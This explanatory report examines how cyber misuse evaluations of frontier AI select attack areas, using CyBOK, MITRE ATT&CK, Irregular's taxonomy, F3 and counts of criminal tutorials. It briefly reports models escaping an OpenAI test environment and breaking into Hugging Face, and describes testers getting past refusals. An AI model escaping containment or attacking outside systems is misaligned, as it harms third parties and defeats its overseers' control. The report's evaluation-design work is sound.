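# Choosing which cyber-attack areas to test in misuse evaluations of frontier AI

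## What a cyber misuse evaluation samples, and why the choice matters

A misuse evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help a person cause harm on purpose. A cyber misuse evaluation does this for offences that target or use computers, such as breaking into a company's network, writing malicious software or defrauding somebody online. The models tested are usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most of these are large language models, which produce text and computer code on request.

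A misuse evaluation can cover only some of what attackers do, because each task needs someone to write it, a safe environment to run it in and a way to score the result. The designers therefore choose which attack areas to test. An attack area is a group of related offensive tasks that the designers treat as one unit, such as phishing (tricking people by message into giving away passwords or money) or vulnerability discovery (finding flaws in software that an attacker could use). A model that fails every task in the tested areas may still help attackers greatly in an untested one.

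The choice of areas matters because a model's results on a few tasks may not represent how it would perform on the rest. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a result on one task may be poor evidence about another, even when the two look related.

### Who runs the tests, and what they test

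Developers test their own models and can do so before anyone else. In July 2026, models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI found a way out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington.

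Governments also run tests. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that misuse testing aims to find out how far advanced AI lowers the barriers for people who want to do real harm. The institute does some of this work with outside firms. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, it worked with Trail of Bits, a security company, on cyber-attacks, and with Faculty AI on the protective measures developers build into their models.

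The name "misuse evaluation" covers capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies, which answer different questions.

A capability test shows whether a model can do an offensive task. Experts at Trail of Bits broke each stage of a cyber-attack into separate tasks, such as discovering vulnerabilities and copying data out of a network, and scored language models against experts on each task. They concluded that the models of the time might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks. That conclusion rested on expert judgement because the project had no comparison group of people working without a model.

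In a safeguard test, the evaluators ask for harmful help and record whether the model refuses, often while trying to get around the refusal. Faculty AI's testers got past the safeguards in use at the time immediately with basic prompting, and more elaborate methods took them a couple of hours. Sometimes the safeguards did not react to the request at all.

An uplift study measures how much difference access to a model makes to what an attacker achieves, so it needs a comparison with similar attackers using other means, such as internet search. The UK AI Safety Institute found early on that models and web search often gave users much the same information. In some cases the models could also coach users and troubleshoot specific problems, which a search engine cannot do, but they were wrong often enough that a novice might end up worse off.

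A model may be capable but refuse to help, or it may refuse nothing but know too little to be useful. Even a capable and willing model may add nothing, because, as NIST points out, bad actors may already have tools that suit them better. CSIS therefore distinguishes between whether a model can complete an impressive task and how much closer it brings a particular actor to a particular harm. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that the field's capability measurements miss what an analysis of operational factors and real-world impact would reveal. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), recommends reporting capability and the robustness of a model's behaviour separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

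Testers have to choose which areas to cover in all of these tests, including safeguard tests, where this choice is easy to forget. If they ask only for malicious software, they don't learn how the model responds to a request to impersonate a company director.

### The attack chain

Trail of Bits worked through an attack stage by stage. A widely used division into stages comes from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, where Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the idea of a "kill chain" from US military doctrine and applied it to intrusions into computer networks. Their chain has seven stages:

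1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses a target and gathers information about it.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious file or program that will open the way in.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets that file or program to the target.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code starts to run, through a flaw in the software or a mistake by the user.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up a lasting foothold on the machine.
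6. Command and control: the machine opens a channel through which the attacker can direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, which is usually to steal data but may be to alter or destroy it, or to move on to other machines.

Hutchins and colleagues described an attack as a chain because the attacker has to complete all seven stages, so blocking any one of them stops the attack.

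An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of tasks matters. Suppose an attack has seven independent stages, and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting through each of six and a 10% chance of getting through the other. The chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 5%. A model that guarantees success at one of the easy stages raises this to about 6%, while a model that raises the hard stage to 90% brings it to about 48%. Evaluators who tested only the easy stages could therefore record excellent performance from a model that would hardly change the outcome. The calculation is simplified, since real attackers can try again after a failure. But NIST makes the same point without the arithmetic, noting that harm to the public often requires completing a series of tasks and that a model may help with only some of them.

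The chain is also based on a particular kind of attacker. Hutchins and colleagues wrote about well-resourced groups that spend years trying to get into networks holding economic or military secrets, and plenty of cybercrime looks nothing like this. The UK institute's own later work includes *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, which covers three scenarios developed with law enforcement and policy experts: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. A romance scam may involve no malicious file and no foothold on anybody's machine, so a designer who took the seven stages as a complete list of what attackers do would leave it out. Both this evaluation and the one by Trail of Bits, which includes vulnerability discovery and data theft, test cyber misuse, but a model could do well on one and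 badly on the other.

### Drawing a sample of attacks

A driving test held only in car parks shows whether a candidate can reverse into a bay, turn in a tight space and stop at a line. But a candidate who passes is also licensed to drive on a motorway at night, which the test didn't cover.

Survey researchers call the subject one wants to draw conclusions about the domain, which here is driving on public roads. The sampling frame is the list from which the examiner draws exercises, and here it contains only car-park manoeuvres. Drawing more exercises from that list, even at random, will never test motorway driving. A gap in the frame is therefore worse than a small sample, because more tasks make a small sample's results more precise, but when the frame has a gap they only add confidence in an answer to the wrong question.

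A better examiner would list car parks, town streets, motorways and night driving, and draw some exercises from each. These subgroups are called strata, and sampling each one separately ensures that none is left out by chance. Coverage is the share of areas in the frame that a test samples at least once, so the car-park test covers one area out of four, or 25%.

Weight is how much an area's result counts in the overall conclusion. It is easy to confuse with the number of tasks. Say the improved test has ten exercises, seven in the car park and one in each of the other settings, and the candidate passes the seven and fails the three. Counting every exercise equally gives a score of 70%. If *s* is the success rate in each setting and *w* its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the general formula is

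overall score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄.

The same candidate, with the same performance, scores 25% if each setting has a weight of one quarter, but 1% if the weights follow each setting's share of serious accidents and we assume that 1% of those accidents happen in car parks. An examiner who doesn't think about weights and takes a plain average over all the exercises still weights each setting by its share of the exercises.

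A plain average across all tasks can hide how a model performs in areas with few tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averaging over unevenly represented subjects hid a model's possible weaknesses in the rarer ones. In a misuse evaluation, the concern is that the average would hide a strength. For example, suppose a test has 90 tasks in one attack area and 10 in another. A model that completes 9 of the 90 and all of the 10 averages 19%, which looks reassuring even though the model completed every task in the smaller area.

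The car-park test lacks content validity. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses this term to mean the extent to which a test's tasks represent the whole ability it claims to measure. The paper presents a tool for searching the contents of existing language-model tests and describes gaps in what they cover. A "poetry" test, for example, may never ask for a haiku. Changing a search from programming in Python to programming in Go, a less common language, sharply reduced the number of available test items, so a good score in "programming" may largely be a good score in Python.

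Cyber offenders hide what they do, and the UK AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that reports of AI-assisted crime do not always name the model involved. A sampling frame compiled from such reports will underrepresent whatever offenders conceal best. Other areas are known but hard to test. NIST says that realistically imitating an attacker can be dangerous or unethical. CSIS adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network or a real crisis, and that, given the recent escapes from test environments, testers should not attempt it.

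### How builders of language-model tests choose their tasks

The best evidence on how carefully people make these choices comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out the clearly unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its creators claimed.

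Many benchmarks had trouble with the first step, which is defining what they measure. A definition appeared in 78.2% of the articles, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that other people use the same term for something else. Without a settled domain, there is no way to tell whether a set of tasks represents it.

The reviewers also looked at how each benchmark's creators picked their tasks. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data set is readily available. It was the only method for 12.3% and one of several for another 27.0%. (The 27% figure sometimes appears alone, even in the paper's own recommendations, but it excludes benchmarks that used only convenience sampling.) Just over half the benchmarks used targeted sampling, in which the designer maps out a space of tasks and deliberately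 picks items within it. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined space.

Bean and colleagues illustrate the harm in convenience sampling with a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so if someone reuses the questions to test a language model, the result will not predict how the model copes with larger numbers, where such models struggle. An evaluator who uses a ready-made set of hacking exercises has much the same problem, because somebody else chose them, perhaps to teach students or to make a good competition.

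The review is limited as evidence about misuse testing. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, and much cyber misuse testing never reaches a conference. Its percentages are also approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately. On the 46 articles that two people assessed, the average agreement score was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether misuse evaluators choose their tasks more carefully than the developers of the reviewed benchmarks did. The UK institute, for example, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results.

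Evaluators can keep their tasks secret and still disclose which areas they test. Bean and colleagues ask designers to state the scope of what they measure, name what they exclude and measure the separate parts separately, and an evaluator could do all of that without publishing a single task. The evaluator would first need a reason for choosing those areas. It could come from a map of security knowledge such as the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a catalogue of what attackers have done such as MITRE ATT&CK, the guides that criminals write for one another, or records of offenders using AI. These sources give different lists, and a model may make little difference in an area that fills a large part of one of them. The evaluator therefore also needs a rule for deciding which areas to include and how much weight to give each.

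## Taxonomies of security knowledge and attacker behaviour

An evaluator can use any of several existing security taxonomies as a sampling frame. CyBOK classifies what people learn about security, and MITRE ATT&CK classifies what intruders do in computer networks. A newer taxonomy, which the security company Irregular wrote for testing AI models, classifies the skills a model might have. Each includes items the others leave out, mostly because their makers had different purposes.

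### CyBOK

CyBOK is a reference guide to cyber security as a field of study. A team led from the University of Bristol wrote it, and the UK government has funded the project since 2017. According to the web page *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)* from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, the NCSC uses CyBOK to describe the content of the degrees and commercial training courses it approves. CyBOK's *Introduction* says the aim was to map established knowledge, without reproducing everything ever written, so that schools, universities and professional trainers could build courses on it.

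Version 1.1, from July 2021, has 21 knowledge areas in five categories:

| Category | Knowledge areas |
|---|---|
| Human, Organisational and Regulatory Aspects | Risk Management and Governance; Law and Regulation; Human Factors; Privacy and Online Rights |
| Attacks and Defences | Malware and Attack Technologies; Adversarial Behaviours; Security Operations and Incident Management; Forensics |
| Systems Security | Cryptography; Operating Systems and Virtualisation Security; Distributed Systems Security; Formal Methods for Security; Authentication, Authorisation and Accountability |
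| Software and Platform Security | Software Security; Web and Mobile Security; Secure Software Lifecycle |
| Infrastructure Security | Applied Cryptography; Network Security; Hardware Security; Cyber-Physical Systems Security; Physical Layer and Telecommunications Security |

CyBOK acknowledges that its areas overlap. Cryptography, for example, appears in two areas that belong to different categories. An evaluator who wrote one task for each area would therefore test some subjects twice.

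Each area has a knowledge tree, a diagram that divides the subject into topics and subtopics. An alphabetical index, CyBOK (2021), matches common terms to areas and helps universities that apply for certification. A university maps the content of its degree to CyBOK, and a panel convened by the NCSC reviews the mapping. A booklet of these mappings, CyBOK (2024), lets employers see how programmes differ and whether their graduates suit a particular role. Breadth is useful in a degree because a student gains something from a module on forensics even if few employers ask for it. How often a given crime happens hardly matters to course design.

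Only two of the 21 areas are mainly about attackers: Adversarial Behaviours, and Malware and Attack Technologies. Most of the others describe how to protect something, although attackers could also exploit the weaknesses they discuss.

CyBOK's *Adversarial Behaviours Knowledge Tree* (2021) begins with types of attacker. It separates cyber-enabled crime, older offences that computers make easier, from cyber-dependent crime, which could not exist without computers. Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for a reward that never arrives, is cyber-enabled, while ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, is cyber-dependent. The tree also has branches for offences between individuals, such as stalking and sextortion, for political activists, and for states engaged in sabotage, espionage or disinformation.

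Another branch lists what a criminal business needs to run. It includes hosting companies that ignore complaints, ready-made kits for exploiting software, people who solve CAPTCHAs, writers of fake content, and money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. Evaluators could get ideas for tests from this branch. For example, if offenders pay people to write convincing fake content, a test could measure whether a model writes it as well as those people do.

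The tree consists only of headings, so it doesn't show how common an offence is, how much harm it does or how hard it is to commit. For example, cyberbullying and ransomware have one heading each, and the heading for monetization rates has no rates under it.

Malware and Attack Technologies is more technical. The summary table in CyBOK (2021) lists this area as covering exploits and distributed malicious systems, along with ways to discover and analyse them. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. A botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers under one operator, is an example of a distributed malicious system. Evaluators could draw on this area for the vocabulary of malware tasks, but discovery and analysis are largely defenders' work, so a model that answered every question in it correctly might simply be good at malware analysis.

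### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, built ATT&CK to give two of its own teams a common way to describe what intruders did. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the organisation had set aside part of its corporate network as a research environment in 2010, where one team imitated known intruders and the other tried to detect them. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics and later extended it to other operating systems, cloud services, mobile phones and industrial control systems.

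A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of reaching that goal. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of the same action. A procedure is a specific way a real group has carried out a technique or sub-technique. For example, phishing is a technique under the tactic Initial Access, phishing with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique, and the emails a certain group sent to its victims are a procedure. A technique can belong to several tactics, since attackers may do the same thing for different reasons.

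The current version is version 20, from 13 October 2026. Its release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), count 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise section, which covers company networks and cloud services. The tactics are:

| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about a target |
| Resource Development | Obtain or build the accounts, servers and tools for an attack |
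| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep access over time |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Stealth | Blend in with normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Disable or interfere with security tools |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the network is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move on to other machines |
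| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Direct the hijacked machines from outside |
| Exfiltration | Take data out of the network |
| Impact | Destroy, alter or block access to data or systems |

Older descriptions of ATT&CK list 14 tactics, including Defense Evasion, which version 19 split into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (April 2026). Under Stealth, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), security tools keep running but miss the attack, while under Defense Impairment the attacker disrupts the tools or their records. Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate lists, each with 12 tactics and 78 techniques, so an evaluation described as covering "ATT&CK" often covers only the Enterprise part.

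Most entries come from public reports of intrusions. Strom and colleagues state that these reports largely concern advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced, often state-backed groups that break into a chosen target and stay there. MITRE also draws on published research by people who attack networks with the owner's permission, and it may include techniques that no criminal has yet been seen using. Its coverage of ordinary crime has grown. An October 2023 revision added financial theft and telephone phishing, and MITRE's *Updates* (2024) mention continued improvements in covering criminal groups. The October 2026 release adds attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

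*A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what the underlying reports contain. The researchers read 150 reports published between 2015 and 2026 and matched each attacker behaviour by hand to an entry in version 19.1 of ATT&CK, in which the paper counts 15 tactics. They made 1,273 matches to 269 different techniques and sub-techniques. Stealth had the most matches, followed by Initial Access, Command and Control, and Execution. The five most common entries included phishing and the encryption of a victim's data, which is central to most ransomware attacks. The researchers took most of the reports from ATT&CK's own references, so the dataset cannot reveal much about behaviour that ATT&CK misses.

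### Irregular's taxonomy

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of frontier models, sets out its taxonomy in *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*. Unlike CyBOK, the taxonomy covers practical skill, not knowledge. The difference matters because a model might explain an attack well and still be unable to carry it out.

A capability, in this taxonomy, is a kind of action or goal. There are five main ones:

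- Gathering intelligence about a target, from outside or inside its network.
- Developing malicious software and other attack tools.
- Using existing tools, including ordinary programs already on the victim's machine.
- Staying hidden during an operation and hard to identify afterwards.
- Getting into a system, by exploiting a flaw or deceiving a person.

A domain is the setting in which someone uses a capability. Irregular gives four examples: industrial and critical infrastructure, mobile devices, long-running operations against a network, and supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services it relies on. Finding a weakness in a website whose code the attacker cannot see is quite different from finding one in a known program on an office computer, even though the capability is the same. Crossing five capabilities with four domains gives 20 combinations to sample from,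 but this number is only illustrative because the domains can overlap and Irregular does not claim to list them all.

Cyber-strengths are abilities, knowledge or access that would let an attacker carry out far more attacks or reach targets that would otherwise be safe. Irregular's examples include breaking widely used encryption and obtaining a major software company's internal documents or code. The label is the closest any of these taxonomies comes to ranking entries by importance, and CyBOK and ATT&CK have no equivalent.

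Irregular explicitly excludes general programming from its taxonomy, partly because the ordinary skills that help with cyber-attacks have no clear boundary and partly because other tests already measure them. It also excludes planning and orchestration because it considers them not specific to cyber security, although it notes that weakness in these areas often holds AI systems back. It leaves the use of human agents and purchases on criminal markets to other kinds of evaluation. The taxonomy has no entry for fraud or for turning stolen goods into money.

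### How evaluations have sampled from ATT&CK

Meta's *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) is an early and simple example. It tested whether models complied with requests for help, using 100 prompts for each of ten ATT&CK categories. Its results are now out of date, but an equal number of prompts per category is still an obvious way to divide up a test.

Equal numbers make it easy to compare categories. If a model complies half the time, the standard error of a result from *n* independent prompts is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). With 100 prompts that is 5 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 10 points either way. If the designers had instead divided the prompts by how often each category appears in incident reports, a rare category might have received five prompts, with a standard error of 22 points, and its result would have been nearly useless. (A hundred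 rewordings of one request are not independent, so the real margin can be wider than the formula suggests.)

A plain average over all 1,000 prompts also gives each category a weight of 10%, but an evaluator can test every category equally and weight the results differently.

Other designers chose tasks by technique, including Anurin, Ng and colleagues in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) and Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues at MITRE in *OCCULT* (2025). Defenders can learn what to look for from a result on a named technique because it concerns an identifiable action, whereas "the model can do Discovery" could mean many things.

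This way of choosing has a less obvious effect on weights. If one tactic has 40 techniques and another has 10, a random draw of techniques will produce about four times as many tasks from the larger tactic, and a plain average will give it about four times the weight. The larger tactic may be more dangerous, or MITRE may simply have had more reports about it and divided it more finely. If the designers pick techniques by hand, they may instead favour those that are easy to build tasks for and score.

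Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by tactic or by technique. A test with 15 tasks, each based on a different technique from a different tactic, would cover all 15 tactics but only 15 of the 227 techniques, or about 7%. Both figures are correct, so a developer can make the same test look thorough or limited by choosing which one to publish.

Choosing by technique also tends to produce tests of single steps, which do not show whether a model can combine steps into a whole attack.

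### Does covering a taxonomy cover the risk?

A team that writes a task for every entry in a taxonomy can use the average score as evidence that it has covered the risk only if the taxonomy is complete and its entries are similar in size and equally important.

The weighted formula from the driving test shows what each premise contributes. The evaluator wants the sum of weight times success rate, *w* × *s*, over everything attackers do. A test that covers the taxonomy gives the average of *s* over the entries on the list. If the list is complete, the average leaves out no part of the weighted sum. If the entries are of comparable size, one or two tasks per entry estimate *s* about equally well for each. If the entries also matter equally, every *w* is the same and the two scores agree.

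ATT&CK had no tactic for disruptive or destructive attacks until 2019, which shows how large a gap in the list can be. Strom and colleagues explain that the existing tactics mainly described intruders who wanted to steal information, and that MITRE added Impact in response to targeted ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and the manipulation of financial transactions. An evaluator who had written a task for every technique in 2018 could have reported full coverage without including one on encrypting a victim's files. That technique is now among the five most common in the reports that Das and colleagues examined.

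In April 2026 MITRE published a separate taxonomy for fraud, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), because fraud involves behaviour that ATT&CK does not describe. In *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) list this behaviour as preparing accounts, manipulating transactions and extracting value. F3 reuses ATT&CK's techniques where they fit and adds two tactics, positioning and monetization. Positioning covers how a fraudster who has gained access prepares for the theft, such as by changing account settings. Monetization covers turning stolen assets into money the fraudster can use. Cunningham and colleagues cite more than $50 billion in losses reported to the FBI from 2020 to 2024.

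F3 has gaps too. In *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)*, Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) limit the first release to financial fraud as banks see it, and they require every incident to include at least one digital technique. Broader lists also leave things out. *Classifications and Diversity of Expertise*, a survey of security expertise, added five categories to CyBOK's, including the political aspects of cyber security, to find out what an analysis misses when it relies on standard divisions. The survey states explicitly that these additions do not complete CyBOK.

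ATT&CK also has a gap that nobody can measure. Strom and colleagues point out that most of the incidents organisations discover never become public. Private contributions and published research partly fill this gap, but ATT&CK still tends to record what victims or security companies were willing to write about.

ATT&CK techniques are also unequal in size. By 2020 some were very broad and others described one narrow action, and MITRE introduced sub-techniques partly to even them out. This helped, but a technique can still contain many procedures. Strom and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect coverage of all of them, particularly since nobody can know them all in advance. One task therefore tests only one procedure, and the model may do better or worse at the others.

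Irregular's list also groups different skills together at the top level. Its capability for getting into a system includes both deceiving people and finding unknown flaws in software. A model could be good at one and bad at the other, so a single score would depend mostly on which tasks the evaluator wrote.

MITRE's split of Defense Evasion into two tactics nearly doubles the weight of this behaviour in an evaluation that weights all tactics equally. When there were 14 tactics, avoiding or weakening defences accounted for 1/14 of the total, or about 7%. Now two of the 15 tactics cover the same behaviour, and together they account for about 13%.

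The boundaries between entries are uncertain, so two evaluators with the same set of tasks could easily report different coverage. When two researchers independently checked a sample of 147 matches for Das and colleagues, their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they changed or dropped 23% of the matches.

The least plausible assumption is that every entry matters equally. For example, the ATT&CK technique System Network Configuration Discovery includes looking up a computer's network settings, which takes one standard command that office technicians use every day. ATT&CK lists it because intruders have used it. A model that can supply the command adds almost nothing to an attacker's abilities, but in an unweighted test the technique counts as much as encrypting a company's data.

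The reports examined by Das and colleagues are also spread unevenly across techniques. Version 19.1 has 697 techniques and sub-techniques, of which the 150 reports matched 269, or 39%. A larger collection would presumably match more, and some of the missing entries may be rare or just rarely written up. But a test that weights every entry equally would give most of its weight to behaviour that does not appear in these reports. Weighting entries by their number of matches would be only a partial fix, because the counts come from intrusions that somebody chose to describe and do not measure the harm done.

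CyBOK cannot supply the missing weights either, because its purpose is to organise what people should learn. Strom and colleagues, who designed ATT&CK at MITRE, do not recommend treating it as a checklist. They tell defenders trying to detect intruders that covering every technique is unrealistic and that some listed behaviour is too ordinary to justify an alarm. An evaluator has even less reason to count every entry equally, because the test is meant to find where a model would make a difference.

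So the argument fails on all three premises. But taxonomies are still useful because they expose omissions that a count of recorded incidents cannot. If no one has yet seen criminals use AI to attack industrial equipment, a test based on past cases will leave that task out, and nobody looking at the count will notice. A designer who works through CyBOK will come to Cyber-Physical Systems Security, which covers computers that control physical machinery, and will at least have to decide whether to include it. Irregular's cyber-strengths serve a similar purpose, since an evaluator should want to know whether a model can break common encryption before anyone has recorded a case of it.

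This reply justifies using a taxonomy to find gaps in a test, but not using its entry counts as weights. It also works only for gaps that the taxonomy doesn't share with the test. Comparing several taxonomies helps with this. For example, CyBOK's tree includes money mules, but Irregular's list doesn't.

### Three attack areas in CyBOK and ATT&CK

Memory-corruption exploits are a good first example because both taxonomies cover software flaws extensively. These exploits make a program read or write parts of memory that it should not touch, which can let an attacker take control of the program. CyBOK covers the underlying flaws in Software Security, the details of exploits in Malware and Attack Technologies, and some of the defences in Operating Systems and Virtualisation Security. This coverage is thorough but spread over areas that serve different courses, and an evaluator would have to decide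 which parts of it amount to an offensive task.

ATT&CK classifies exploits by what the attacker gains, regardless of the type of flaw. Exploiting a public website comes under Initial Access, and using an exploit to obtain higher permissions comes under Privilege Escalation. Strom and colleagues say that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software and direct readers to other MITRE catalogues for that. Finding a new flaw and writing a working exploit can take experts months. Because this work happens before the intrusion, it falls under Resource Development, where developing exploits is only one of many sub-techniques. Irregular's taxonomy is more useful here because it separates finding unknown flaws, writing exploits for them, and recognising systems that have a known flaw. A model may be good at only one of these.

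Phishing fits both taxonomies better, although CyBOK splits it across two areas. It has its own heading in the Adversarial Behaviours tree, where malicious attachments also appear as a way of infecting computers. The reasons people fall for such messages belong to Human Factors, the area on how behaviour affects security. A test based only on CyBOK's material about attackers could therefore have a model write a phishing message without measuring whether the message would persuade anyone.

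ATT&CK lists phishing mainly under Initial Access, as a way into a network, with a separate entry for phishing for information under Reconnaissance. This suits an intruder who wants a company's files better than a fraudster, such as a romance scammer, who wants a payment from the victim. An evaluator who followed the tactics in order would score the fraudster's opening message and then move on to tasks the fraudster never has to perform, without testing the conversation that leads to the payment. A single entry for phishing also doesn't show whether to test a crude message sent to a million people or weeks of correspondence with one person.

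Payment-card fraud fits worst of all, because CyBOK covers it only in pieces. The Adversarial Behaviours tree has headings for card skimming (copying the data from a card as its owner uses it), for "dumpz" and "fullz" (trade names for stolen card and identity records), and for mules who receive and forward goods. CyBOK also mentions card payments when discussing how criminals get paid. These entries cover most of the topics an evaluator needs but not the sequence that links them, so someone would have to work out how an offender turns a stolen card number into usable money.

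ATT&CK covers the theft of card data from a retailer's network quite well, since that is an ordinary intrusion ending in Collection and Exfiltration. But an offender can buy the data instead and never enter a network. The offender must then use the card without the bank noticing and turn the purchases into cash, and the nearest ATT&CK entry for this is a general technique for financial theft. F3's Positioning, Execution and Monetization tactics describe this part much better. However, F3 requires a digital technique, which could exclude a thief who copies a card at a till and spends with the copy in shops. Bergeron and colleagues also wrote F3's first version from the bank's perspective, and the bank sees the transactions but not how the offender learned to make them.

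## What criminal tutorials teach

Offenders learn much of their trade from one another, partly through criminal tutorials, which are written guides posted on underground forums or channels to teach others how to commit an offence. Radware, a security company that watches these forums, says in *Hacker Persona Part 2* that newcomers can learn only through tutorials and hands-on experience because techniques change so quickly.

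Criminal tutorials show what offenders think is worth explaining, which neither CyBOK nor ATT&CK records. An evaluator can see which skill the author chose to teach, how much the author expected readers to know already, and the order of the steps.

In 2026, the security company Flare analysed one such guide, which teaches readers to make money from weaknesses in other people's systems. According to SC Media's *Underground forum tutorial simplifies vulnerability exploitation for novice hackers*, it takes the reader from finding a weakness to getting paid for it, and plays down the need for advanced programming. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *「プログラミング不要」で広がる犯罪の入り口* (2026) that the guide reappeared on at least four other forums. Some readers asked how to contact the author privately, and others said they had finished many hacking courses but still couldn't apply what they had learned.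 Flare attributed the guide's popularity to its clarity, since the techniques weren't new.

These readers can't program much and have ready-made tools, so a task in which a model writes a new exploit from scratch would reveal little about how much it could help them. The guide ends with payment, a stage that ATT&CK barely covers. The complaints about courses suggest that these readers know how an attack works but struggle to carry one out, and an evaluator could build a task around that difficulty. But this is a single guide, and it drew attention because it was popular. Finding out which subjects offenders teach most would require counting them across a large collection of tutorials.

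### Radware's count

Radware's *Inside Hacker’s Tutorials* (July 2026) covers 8,870 tutorial posts that the company collected between December 2022 and April 2026. The posts came from 24 forums on the deep and dark web, which ordinary search engines mostly don't reach. Removing reposts left 3,034 unique guides, so each guide appeared about 2.9 times on average.

Carding (stealing payment-card data and using it fraudulently) and identity theft rose from 19% of the tutorials in 2024 to 38% in 2026, when they were by far the largest subject. Over the same period, search-engine and affiliate manipulation fell from 33% to 13%. This subject covers tricks for pushing a web page up the search results or collecting commission on sales the offender did not generate. Guides to cashing out, or turning stolen data into money, roughly tripled within the new material. Help Net Security's *New tutorials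 on underground hacking forums have roughly doubled* (2026) adds that phishing and offensive security also gained share.

The shares alone can mislead because the forums' total output of new guides changed a lot. It fell during 2024 to about 45 a month, stayed there until mid-2025, and reached 110 to 140 a month in 2026. (Radware calls this a rough doubling, but the figures imply a rise of 2.4 to 3.1 times.) At 45 guides a month, a 19% share is about 9 carding guides, while 38% of 110 to 140 is between 42 and 53. The same calculation for search-engine and affiliate manipulation gives about 15 guides a month before and 14 to 18 after, which suggests that this subject may have lost share mainly because the forums produced so many more guides about everything else. These counts are approximate, because output was higher earlier in 2024 and the yearly shares may not fit these monthly rates exactly.

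Only 29% of the tutorials named a particular brand or platform, and Radware sorted those tutorials by the target's industry. The last column of this table multiplies Radware's figures by 0.29 to give each industry's share of all tutorials.

| Industry of the named target | Share of tutorials that name a target | Approximate share of all tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 33.5% | 9.7% |
| Social media | 30.8% | 8.9% |
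| E-commerce and retail | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| Payments and financial technology | 10.4% | 3.0% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Telecom and social media companies are the targets in 64% of the tutorials that name one, but that is only about 19% of all tutorials. Radware explains that fraudsters need phone and social-media accounts to intercept one-time passcodes, pass as verified users and convert stolen card data into cash. The person who loses money may therefore be a cardholder whose phone number the offender needed for a few minutes, rather than the company named in the tutorial.

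Many of the guides cover both how to get into an account and how to profit from it, according to Help Net Security, so they could be a source for the sequence of steps in payment-card fraud, which CyBOK lacks.

Radware sells security products, so it benefits when customers believe that threats are growing. Its figures may still be right, and some of its findings make the forums look less impressive than their volume suggests. But the full data are not public, so outsiders can't check how the company sorted guides into subjects. A guide to phishing for card numbers, for example, could reasonably go under phishing or carding, and a different rule for such cases would change both shares.

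### What other collections contain

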